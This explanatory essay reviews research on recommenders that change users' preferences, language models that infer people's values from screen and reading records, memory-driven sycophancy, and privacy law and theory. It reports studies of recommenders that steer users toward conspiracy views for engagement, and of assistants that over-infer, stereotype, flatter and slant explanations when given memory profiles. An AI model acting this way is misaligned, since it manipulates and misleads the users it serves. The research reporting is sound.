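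Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, showing how much the user likes each kind of content. Each item has a matching list, x, showing how much of each kind it contains. The item's value to the user is x · u, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The user's preferences can change after each choice.

The researchers propose estimating these changes before a company releases a new recommender. They train a program on past records to predict how people's preferences would develop under it, then compare the result with changes they consider safe. One option is to count only unchanged preferences as safe. Another is to use the preferences people would develop if the system recommended items at random. For the items a person chooses, the difference is

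D = the sum of (x · u_now − x · u_safe)

Suppose Ruth's liking for crime stories was 0.2 in January and is 0.9 in March, when she reads ten stories that are entirely about crime. If we use her January preferences as the baseline, D is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 7. If random recommendations would have raised her liking to 0.3, and we use that as the baseline instead, D is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 6. A high D means the app is satisfying preferences she probably wouldn't have without it.

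Carroll and colleagues tested how recommenders change the preferences of simulated users. A recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. On the researchers' measure, the recommender that planned ahead scored 35% worse than the one that didn't, which scored 40% worse than a recommender they had penalised for changing preferences.

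These results show that the incentive can exist, but not how much real platforms change people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how often such harmful changes happen in practice. Their method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a wrong assumption, such as treating angry clicks as signs of liking, could distort the results.

### Which preferences to serve

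Even a system that could predict these changes perfectly would need to know whether to serve the person's old preferences or the new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function that scores each outcome for the person depends on the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

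In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the idea at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. If the system scores each showing by what Bob wants at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories in all ten rounds scores 800 in total. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come close to scoring this way, because they count each click as a success when it happens.

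Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the system first learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him believing them. The researchers also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he starts out approving of his unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

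Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find faults in all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Others are so cautious that they would often prevent the system from doing anything. The researchers also point out that we can't judge the influence from the numbers alone. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with something Bob would be glad to have learned, the scores could stay the same even though the influence would now seem desirable.

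Part of what makes something a value is that the person endorses it on reflection, but this doesn't fully solve the problem either. A convert may reflect carefully and approve of a conversion that would have horrified their former self. It still helps to ask how the change came about. If Ruth came to oppose the hotel after hearing both sides, her new opinion is better evidence of what she values than if an app had hidden one side from her.

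Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of whose preferences count. Suppose an assistant has chosen Ruth's news since January, and in March she asks it to write to the council opposing the hotel. A sensible friend in its position would tell her that most of what she had read was about crime, offer her some of the stories she hadn't seen, and ask whether she still wanted to send the letter.

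## Language models that infer values from a person's records

An assistant writing to the council for Ruth would probably work from a few sentences that a language model had written about her from her records, not from her score for universalism. Sentences can include things a score leaves out, such as a guess at why she read about the hotel, but a guess written as a plain sentence is easy to mistake for a fact.

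### From screenshots to sentences

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that keeps a running description of a person based on anything they do on a computer. It takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a model that can read images turns them into text. A second language model then writes propositions, short statements about what the person does, knows, believes or prefers. Each proposition has a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a decay score, which affects how quickly the proposition loses weight as it ages.

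In one example, based on Shaikh's own habits, the screenshots show someone switching between a draft paper and YouTube. The model first writes an explanation (the user seems distracted by an ice cream recipe video) and then a proposition (the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing"), with a confidence of 6. Later it writes that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. The program looks for earlier propositions similar to each new one, and the model reconciles them. The result here is the proposition that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

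The model writes the 10 after reading both propositions and the observations behind them, rather than calculating it from the two 6s with a formula. The two observations support the inference that the person likes ice cream recipes, but "distracted" is a judgement about the habit, and someone who enjoys a short break between paragraphs could reasonably reject it.

To test the program, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run it on their last 200 emails. Each person judged ten of its propositions, and they rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence.

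Overall, though, the confidence scores added little. Shaikh and colleagues assessed them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the proposition is right, 0 if it is wrong). The program scored 0.17, where lower is better. Giving every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). Being too cautious hurt the program's score most, though this is a safer mistake than overconfidence when describing people.

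Some of the accurate propositions were also easy to get right. One was that a participant knew investing could lose money, which is true of most adults. Others came closer to values. The program concluded from emails about food deliveries that one participant valued convenience and was willing to pay for it, though someone with a broken oven might place the same orders. Another participant found that a proposition with a fairly high confidence score came from a phishing email. The program had treated the email as a sign of the participant's interests, even though the participant hadn't chosen it, as with an autoplayed video.

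### From sentences to motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026) aimed to explain people's behaviour as well as record it. Their program also starts from screenshots and writes factual observations about each day. A language model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with one another, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. One observation can support several insights. The model then groups insights from different days in the same way to find recurring motives.

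At this last step the model works only from the earlier insights, so if it misreads something on Tuesday, the mistake can reach the final profile without another check against that day's observations.

Suppose Ruth had both programs on her laptop in March and had reserved her library books online. The following table shows an invented but plausible path from her reading to a claim about her values.

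| Step | What the model might write | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Ruth opened an article about the hotel on 11 March | Ruth was using the laptop |
| Proposition | Ruth is following the hotel plan (confidence 9) | She chose the article |
| Speculative proposition | Ruth is worried about how the town will treat asylum seekers (confidence 4) | She read it out of sympathy |
| Revision after ten more articles | Ruth cares deeply about refugees (confidence 9) | Each article is separate evidence of sympathy |
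| Insight from one day | Ruth is looking for a more ethical way to live | The articles, the Quaker book and the cookbook share a motive |
| Insight from the whole month | Ruth wants to live by her principles, but escapes into fantasies of wealth when they become demanding | The night of yacht videos was a lapse |

Each sentence follows smoothly from the last, but Ruth would have left the same record if she had been frightened. If the third row had listed a worry about crime near the hotel, the same steps could have produced a profile of a woman who values security and reads about Quakers and cooking to calm herself.

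Requiring a minimum amount of evidence for each claim could stop this process earlier. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set such a requirement when they built a test for personal assistants from more than a million social media events. About 95% of the events were implicit signals, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. For each of the clearer events, a language model suggested up to three preferences that might explain it, and the researchers kept only those that enough other events supported.

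An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point and an implicit one for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit actions or 50 points from implicit ones, which means 100 implicit actions. A short-term interest needed three points. A single skipped post never counted as dislike, because the person might have been busy.

Under this rule, Ruth's eleven articles would score about five points, enough for a short-term interest in the hotel but not a lasting preference. That seems sensible. But the rule counts events regardless of the reasons for them, so someone who read a columnist every day for a year out of hatred could easily pass the threshold for liking the columnist.

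Jiang and colleagues also had a model infer "hidden personas", the motives behind each user's preferences. Nobody can confirm these motives, because the users are synthetic and no real person matches any of them. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset combined the histories of about ten real people into each user.

### Deeper, but perhaps less accurate

Zhao and colleagues asked nine people to record their screens for at least four days, then rate statements about themselves produced by the latticing program and by Shaikh and colleagues' program. The participants gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

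The latticing program's insights scored much higher for depth (1.17 on average, against −0.37 for the other program), meaning that they revealed something important about who the person was and not just what they did. They scored somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights gained depth without sacrificing accuracy. But a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy, and the lower score weakly suggests there was one.

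As with the profiles in *The Neighborhood*, participants may also have accepted descriptions that were merely vague or flattering. Zhao and colleagues could have checked for this by including some insights written about other participants. If people had rated those almost as highly as their own, the insights' apparent depth would have come from the writing style.

In a second study, with 12 other people, one participant read an insight that described cooking with friends as a problem because it conflicted with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that he should cook less. The observations could show how he divided his evenings but not whether he valued friendship more than doing more research, so the model's insight relied on an assumption.

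Another participant said that several insights described who she was during spring break, when the program happened to observe her, rather than how she saw herself in general. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overinterpret behaviour, and one participant called some of the results "dramatized".

### One person, several profiles

Profiles like these can also be wrong if people express different values in different settings. *Value Faces* examines this with private messages. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs, each from a single relationship or group. The program splits each log into conversations wherever at least two hours pass between messages. A language model then rates how the participant expresses each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5 (a strong expression of it).

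The same person expressed different values in different relationships. One man showed more power and less benevolence in the chat for a project he led than in one for a project where he was an ordinary member. Using only the ratings, a second program matched unseen conversations to the right relationship 37% of the time, compared with 23% by chance.

Before seeing any results, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a particular value. Of their definite answers, 71% matched the program's. This figure probably overstates the program's overall accuracy, because the researchers asked about the largest differences it had found.

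The model could also answer "no data" when a conversation contained no evidence for or against a value. In early tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that simply hadn't come up. Suppose Ruth discusses refugees in two of ten conversations, and the model rates both 5 for universalism. If it marks the other eight "no data", her average is 5. If it gives them 1 because she was arranging lifts and discussing the weather, her average falls to 1.8, and she appears to oppose a value she expressed every time it was relevant. (The real program also gives more weight to conversations that reveal more.)

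A program that reads media records needs the option to report that it has no evidence about a value, because most of what people read gives no evidence about most values. For example, a month of reading football reports doesn't show that someone opposes equality.

Reading also varies by setting. A teacher's work laptop may contain only lesson plans, while the same teacher's library history shows ten years of books about prisons. *Value Faces* does not treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, and warns against treating what people express as an imperfect measurement of an underlying trait. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. His statement is better evidence of what he endorses than his messages to friends, because he may never have had a reason to mention his ambitions to them.

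Even when a value comes up, the model can misinterpret it. It rated one participant low on universalism because of a joke he had made to his mother. In another case, it interpreted a man's efforts to finish a task as concern for his group, when he "just wanted to get things done".

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

The "no data" option helps only if models use it, and they often guess at missing details when a task encourages it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this in *The Personalization Mirage* with a test called MirageBench. They invented or adapted 150 fictional people and gave 12 language models three facts about each, such as a job and a hobby. The models then did six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the person's home.

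Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified each claim in the responses as acceptable if it restated the facts or went one reasonable step further, and as over-inference if it relied on a stereotype or had no basis. A human who classified 400 of the claims agreed with the model about over-inference in 95% of cases.

Recent models and older, smaller ones all made claims that went beyond the evidence, from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the person had said.

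These rates depend heavily on the task. About 27% of claims were over-inferences when the models chose a present, compared with 58% when they described the person's home. Part of this result comes from the task itself, because nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing something. Sun and colleagues also counted a claim as an over-inference if it was true of the fictional person but didn't follow from the three facts. That is the right way to test whether a model has good reasons for what it writes, but it means the figures don't measure how often the claims were false.

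The models did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them directly to list what they could infer and give their evidence. The same judge found only 0.7 to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. Models can therefore often recognise which inferences have support, but they don't use this ability consistently when writing for the user.

MirageBench used stated facts, so its percentages don't apply directly to reading records. A long record contains more information than three facts, which could leave fewer gaps to fill. But each item is more ambiguous, since borrowing a vegetarian cookbook is weaker evidence that someone is vegetarian than their saying so. We don't know which of these differences matters more.

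The tendency to fill gaps probably does carry over to inferring values. Inferring what Ruth values is more like describing a home than choosing a present, because the answer isn't in the record and the model has to construct it. The model could then use stereotypes to fill in what her reading doesn't show. If it knows that Ruth is 70 and reads her local newspaper, it may describe her as traditional for the same reason that it gives software engineers minimalist apartments.

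Over-inference becomes more serious if a system stores its inferences. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues gave the models eight rounds of conversation with two fictional people and had them update a written profile after each round. GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them between rounds.

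Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later round contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to retain earlier attributes, so some accumulation was inevitable. Two smaller models replaced most of their attributes each round, which avoids accumulation but loses information. The study covered two people, which is too few for precise estimates.

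### When an assistant acts on the profile

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep information about users between sessions, and that assistants with memory usually receive their notes about a person as plain text at the start of each conversation. The information available to an assistant can include media records. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that Meta's assistant can use their Facebook and Instagram activity.

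One danger is sycophancy, or agreeing with people or flattering them too much. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts. These were adapted from Reddit posts, and other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

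The table shows how often this happened when the model had no information about the student, and how the rate changed when it received either the student's full conversations or a short memory profile based on them.

| Model | No information | With full conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
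| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a summary of the conversations increased sycophancy much more than the conversations themselves did. The summary added no facts but came with an instruction to personalise the response, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information about the student. Unrelated conversations, which revealed nothing about the student, also made Gemini and Llama more agreeable. An assistant can therefore become more flattering whether or not its profile of the user is right.

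The accuracy of a model's inferences mattered more for politics. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A model with a correct profile can thus give someone a slanted account that feels balanced to them, and errors in the profile could slant the account towards views they don't hold.

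Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with lists of stored memories. Some questions called for an objective answer that shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs, but those beliefs distorted the median model's answer in 97% of cases. In another set, the median model brought irrelevant memories from one part of the user's life into another in 53% of cases. These results show that the weakness is widespread, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

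*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions, scoring them on how well they avoid irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory reduced the scores by 26 to 61%. The memory systems retrieved notes about the user even when the question had nothing to do with them, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made useful personalisation worse.

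Suppose Ruth's profile wrongly says she opposes the hotel. When she asks for a neutral summary of the council's consultation, the assistant begins with complaints about crime. When she asks whether a neighbour was unfair to call a petition against the hotel cruel, it assures her that people who sign such petitions have legitimate concerns. If a program is also taking screenshots of her screen, these answers may become further evidence that she is worried about crime.

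Profiles can be useful too. When Zhao and colleagues used their insights to guide an assistant, participants thought its suggestions met their underlying needs better than those of an assistant that knew only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), though they found both equally useful in the short term. Whether an uncertain profile is good enough depends on what the assistant will do next.

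Shaikh and colleagues built this idea into an assistant called Gumbo. Before interrupting someone with a suggestion, it compares the expected value of speaking with that of staying quiet. If P is the probability that the suggestion is useful, Gumbo should speak when

P × benefit − (1 − P) × cost of a wrong suggestion > −P × cost of missing a useful one

which is the same as

P > cost of a wrong suggestion ÷ (benefit + cost of a wrong suggestion + cost of missing a useful one)

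If all three quantities are 1, the assistant should speak whenever P is above 33%, which might be reasonable for recommending an article about the hotel. If sending the council a letter on the wrong side would be 20 times as harmful as recommending the wrong article, the threshold for writing the letter rises to 20/22, or 91%. A verdict that is correct for 59% of people would justify recommending the article but not writing the letter.

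The formula doesn't correct for a bad profile, because Gumbo gets its estimates from a language model that reads the same profile. If the profile describes Ruth as passionately opposed to the hotel, the model may overestimate both the chance that she wants the letter and the benefit of sending it.

### Profiles that people can correct

The simplest protection is to let people see the profile and change it. Gumbo has a page where users can read, edit, delete or add propositions. If the program's confidence in a proposition falls to zero, it normally stops using the proposition but keeps it on record so that people can see past conclusions.

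Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the person, inferred from identifiable evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could then treat "Ruth told me she supports the plan" differently from "Ruth seems to support the plan, based on eleven articles".

Meta uses a similar distinction in a system that now affects what people see on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model infers interests from a person's recent activity and writes them as short labels, such as "Painting". The system links each interest to events in the person's history and, in the configuration the researchers chose, drops interests with fewer than three supporting events. Instagram users can view and edit the list through Your Algorithm and Tune Your Explore.

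The system stores interests that people declare separately from those it infers. People can declare an interest without any supporting behaviour, and the system doesn't treat the declaration as evidence of past behaviour. If someone removes an interest, later inferences can't restore it unless the person changes that decision. Without this rule, a woman who removed "Luxury yachts" could find it back on her list after reading about yachts on another sleepless night.

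Guo and colleagues contrast this with more common controls, which let people adjust a service's preset topics, change the accounts they follow or react to individual items. Reacting to a single video doesn't show people what the system has inferred about them, or whether their correction lasted.

When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41% of rejections, was that the user had viewed the content without being personally interested in it. Another 29% of rejected interests had been only temporary. We would expect such mistakes from curiosity and passing moods, and the users could identify them easily.

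Interests are easier to infer correctly than values, though. "Asylum hotels" could accurately describe an interest of a volunteer, a frightened neighbour and a journalist. All three might approve the label, but it wouldn't show why they read the stories. The label may be enough for choosing videos, but an assistant that represents people needs information about their reasons.

On average, 79.6% of a user's newly declared interests led to a matching video later the same day. People liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the matching ones slightly more often and spent about 10% less time on them. This resembles the difference between films people queue for later and films they watch tonight. A company that looked only at viewing time might conclude that people were wrong about their own interests, when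 they may have been declaring interests they wanted to develop.

Corrections also have limits. Users see only the highest-ranked part of the list, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the list shows everything the recommender has learned. Removing an interest doesn't remove every related video either. A newer method that demotes similar content reduced the same-day return of unwanted interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, so most of what that filter missed still appeared.

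Showing people the evidence can help them find mistakes. Participants in *Value Faces* could open the conversations behind each rating, which is how the man whose joke had lowered his universalism score found out why. But evidence can also persuade people to accept a profile. The man who cooked with his friends briefly wondered whether he had a problem. Another participant found that some results were the opposite of his own answers, read the model's explanations, and decided he couldn't dispute its logic. He may have learned something about himself or given in to a well-written argument.

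People's approval of a profile is therefore weaker evidence if they have already read it. In *Value Faces*, participants described their values and relationships before seeing any results. An assistant could do the same by asking Ruth what she thinks of the hotel plan, and why, before showing her what it has inferred from her reading.

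## Using records that people did not offer for this purpose

When Ruth borrowed a history of the Quakers, the library recorded the loan so it could get the book back. If an assistant later uses that record to infer her values, that is a secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one for which somebody gave or collected it. People can object to this even if the inference is correct.

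### The objection, premise by premise

The objection starts from the claim that people don't expect others to treat what they read as a statement of opinion. They do expect this when they sign a petition, but someone who opens an article is only trying to find something out. There are exceptions, such as a man who reads his party's newspaper on the train so that people will notice it, but the claim is true of most borrowing and nearly all late-night browsing.

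According to the objection, then, turning the record into a value profile changes what the act of reading means. When Ruth opened the eleven articles, she was following a story about a hotel. In the profile, each one becomes an answer to a question about her character that nobody asked her. A critic could rightly reply that nothing done in April can change what Ruth did in March, but once she knows about the profile, her next click will count as a statement whether she wants it to or not. This part of the objection is therefore stronger for future reading than for past.

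Ruth may have ticked a box that let the newspaper use her data. The objection is that this wasn't real consent, because she could not have foreseen what would be inferred from it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, points out that consent looks like a strong requirement in European law but achieves little in practice, since many people click "I agree" on anything. Reading the terms carefully wouldn't have helped Ruth much either, because what a program can infer from the articles she read depends on what other records it has, and perhaps on a language model that didn't exist when she ticked the box.

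People foresee some uses of their records more clearly than others. People who use a streaming service expect it to recommend films based on what they have watched, but few expect an assistant to infer from that history how they feel about asylum seekers.

The last part of the objection is that a company can profit from a profile that is right about most people, while the people it is wrong about are harmed and have trouble proving the mistake. Ruth could use the newspaper's log to show that she never opened an article, but not to disprove a claim that she read the articles out of fear. To dispute that claim, she would have to explain what she really thinks about the hotel, which she may have preferred to keep to herself.

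A perfectly accurate program would answer the complaint about mistakes but none of the others.

### Contextual integrity

Not all secondary use is objectionable. Hardly anyone would mind a library counting its loans to decide which books to buy, although this uses the loan records for a new purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, helps explain why some secondary uses are acceptable and others aren't. She argues that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than to stay secret. For example, a doctor who passes on what a patient said respects those norms if it goes to a specialist, but violates them if it goes to the patient's employer.

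To describe a flow of information, we need to know who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. The table below compares two flows that begin with Ruth's loan.

| | Ordinary loan | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth, at the library desk | The library's computer system |
| Recipient | Library staff | An assistant, and perhaps the council |
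| Kind of information | The title of a book | A claim about what she values |
| Terms | The library uses it to get the book back | The assistant uses it to speak for her |

Almost everything has changed, including the information itself. The claim that Ruth is drawn to pacifism is an inference from a title she gave the library, not something she told anyone.

Although the theory draws its norms from existing practice, Nissenbaum allows new flows of information if they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones do. A library exists partly so that people can explore ideas freely, so a profile that made borrowers cautious would be hard to defend on those grounds. AI assistants are harder to judge, because people have used them for only a few years and have no settled norms about what an assistant may conclude from their reading.

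### Reading as part of thinking

The American legal scholar Julie Cohen has argued that reading deserves more protection than most other behaviour. "A Right to Read Anonymously" (1996) responded to software that would let publishers charge for each use of a digital work and record who had read what. Cohen argued that reading is so closely connected with thought and speech that the US Constitution's protection of free speech should also cover anonymous reading. People who have to read under observation aren't free to work out what to say, even if they can speak freely. "Examined Lives" (2000) argued that constant monitoring of people's false starts would push their choices "toward the bland and the mainstream".

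Neil Richards developed a related idea in the 2008 article "Intellectual Privacy" and a later book of the same name. Intellectual privacy is protection from surveillance and interference while people form ideas by thinking, reading and talking to people they trust. Richards argues that new and unpopular ideas need this protection most, because people test them privately before they are ready to defend them.

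These arguments matter especially for inferring values, because people often read as part of working out what they value. The churchgoer with five books by atheists may not yet know what she believes. A profile that labels her a doubter assigns her a conclusion she hasn't reached, and could influence what she decides if her family or church saw it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar view of privacy as freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's own identity.

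The constitutional part of the argument has limited reach because the US Constitution mainly restrains governments, and companies hold most reading records. The broader argument also depends on the factual claim that people read differently when they think someone is watching. If they didn't, monitoring could still be offensive, but it would do less damage to their thinking.

### The case for using the records

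People who defend inference from behaviour can point out that someone browsing alone has nobody to impress, unlike someone filling in a questionnaire. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how this reasoning became standard among engineers who build recommender systems. By the time YouTube began ranking videos by watch time, around 2011 and 2012, researchers had argued that behaviour reveals preferences that ratings miss. Behavioural data is also more plentiful than ratings, doesn't depend on how people interpret a rating scale, and records what people do rather than what they say they do.

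A record can be free of posing and still not measure a person's values. Gamba and colleagues say it is unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or promotes videos that people find gripping and later regret.

A better argument is that people may gain from being understood. Some find it hard to say what matters to them, and a description based on years of reading might help them notice it. Others don't have time to explain themselves to every service they use. An assistant that had already inferred that Ruth cares about animals could leave foie gras off her birthday menu without asking her. Someone who refuses all such inferences will get advice meant for the average person.

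These benefits justify offering people a profile more clearly than they justify making one without asking. Most of us would think we should ask before reading someone's diary, even though a diary is also candid and reading it might help us choose a better present for its owner.

### Eighteen people and their chat histories

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how people react to inferences about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, they showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. The team adapted the program that Shaikh and colleagues had built to write propositions from screenshots. Participants could trace each inference to the messages behind it.

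After exploring the results for about 15 minutes, each participant chose one inference from each of six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. The researchers' program then added the remaining inference in each category that it classified as most sensitive. One participant was missing one inference, which left 215 in total. Participants rated each inference on several five-point scales.

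Afterwards, participants reported feeling more interested (4.33 on average) than upset (1.67). Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97. One participant compared the tool to a journal and said it revealed patterns he hadn't seen in his own chat logs.

Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that participants found intrusive scored 1.74 for comfort when they were also surprising, compared with 3.17 when they were expected. This supports the part of the objection about foresight.

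Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the program took a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about the participant. This is much like assuming that a reader shares the opinions in an article. In another case, a participant complained, "I only asked you one time," after the program inferred a lasting habit from a single request.

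Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. One was about legal records and gender identity, and others revealed unpublished research. A program that never made mistakes would have avoided the 22 misrepresentations but not these 15. Participants didn't think 23 of the accurate inferences were worth the system having, and some of these may have been among the 15. One man, for instance, used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to store anything about his family.

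Participants also cared about who would use an inference and why. The table shows their average comfort out of 5.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the person | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

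Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy were fairly comfortable with the platform using the inferences (3.56). Participants saw the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with, and advertisers as outsiders who might exploit their weaknesses, such as a health problem. Contextual integrity would predict this. However, each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings don't show whether people objected more to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising.

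Tools that would act for the person scored lowest. That is a warning for anyone building an assistant to write Ruth's letters. Some participants wanted to approve each action first. Others had trouble picturing such tools, so their answers may change as the tools become familiar.

The participants were mostly young, knew a lot about AI, and had agreed to upload their chat histories, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most people are. They had also typed their messages to ChatGPT themselves. We can't tell from this study whether people would be less comfortable with inferences from what they had only read, because they never addressed it to anyone, or would mind less, because a reading record may seem less personal than a conversation.

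### Readers who know someone is watching

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed how much internet traffic the agency could monitor. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures to test whether surveillance discourages reading. In "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016), Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of words the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

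Views of these articles fell by roughly 20% after the disclosures, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Penney found no similar break in groups of less sensitive articles, so a general change in Wikipedia's traffic probably doesn't explain the fall. But the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Page views also don't show who stopped reading or why.

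People fear the police or the intelligence services more than a slightly wrong recommendation, so a value profile might have a much smaller effect on what they read or look up. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that commercial tracking could also make people hesitate to look up medical information or read about certain political subjects, but this is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

People also change their behaviour to influence what a program recommends. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues built a music player and told participants different things about how it learned. Those told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they also adapted their behaviour to recommenders in everyday life. Some ignored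 things they liked because they didn't want to see too much of the same.

These habits weaken a record as evidence. In the earlier example, 30% of people with a certain value read a magazine, compared with 10% of everyone else, so reading it raised the probability that someone held the value from 20% to 43%. Now suppose the town's residents discover that a program is scoring their reading.

- If everyone becomes half as likely to read the magazine, the likelihood ratio is still 3. The program learns as much from each reader as before, but has half as many readers to learn from.
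- If only people who hold the value become nervous, and half of them stop reading, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 27%.
- If the value is fashionable, and the share of other people who read the magazine doubles because they want a flattering profile, the probability also falls to 27%.

Scoring people on their reading records can occasionally make a record stronger evidence. If innocent people stopped reading about poisons and poisoners didn't, anyone still reading about them would be more likely to be a poisoner. But poisoners have the strongest reason to hide their reading, for example by using someone else's computer.

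It is difficult to get both consent and candid records. People can't consent to a program inferring their values unless they know about it, but once they know, they may choose what to read with the program in mind. The argument that behaviour shows people's values more accurately than survey answers therefore works only while people are unaware of how others will use records of their behaviour.

Asking for records that already exist makes it less likely that people chose their reading to make an impression. Ruth could decide in April whether an assistant may use her reading from March, when she had no reason to choose it with the assistant in mind. Monteiro and colleagues similarly asked participants for old conversations. The people who agree won't be typical, because those with something to hide are more likely to refuse. This hardly matters for an assistant that serves only the person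 who agreed. The method works fully only once, since Ruth will know in May that someone may ask again.

### Robert Bork's videos

In 1987, President Reagan nominated Judge Robert Bork to the Supreme Court. As Kunzelman (2026) recounts in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*, a video shop clerk gave a reporter from the *Washington City Paper* a list of 146 films that Bork had rented. The paper published an article about them just before the Senate hearings. The Senate rejected Bork, but the article outraged politicians in both parties. Congress responded in 1988 by passing the Video Privacy Protection Act, which gives video records special protection.

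Bork's video rental list revealed very little about his values. Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, describes the article about the list as an attempt to see into the conservative judge's mind, and reports that Bork mostly turned out to like James Bond and Alfred Hitchcock. Millions of people who disagreed with his views liked them too. Mark also says the article played no part in Bork's defeat. Congress still objected to the disclosure.

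With some exceptions, the Act forbids video providers from disclosing what an identifiable customer has watched unless the customer consents. The original bill also covered library loans, but Congress dropped that part, so the Act would give more protection to a record of Ruth watching videos about yachts than to a record of her borrowing a book about the Quakers.

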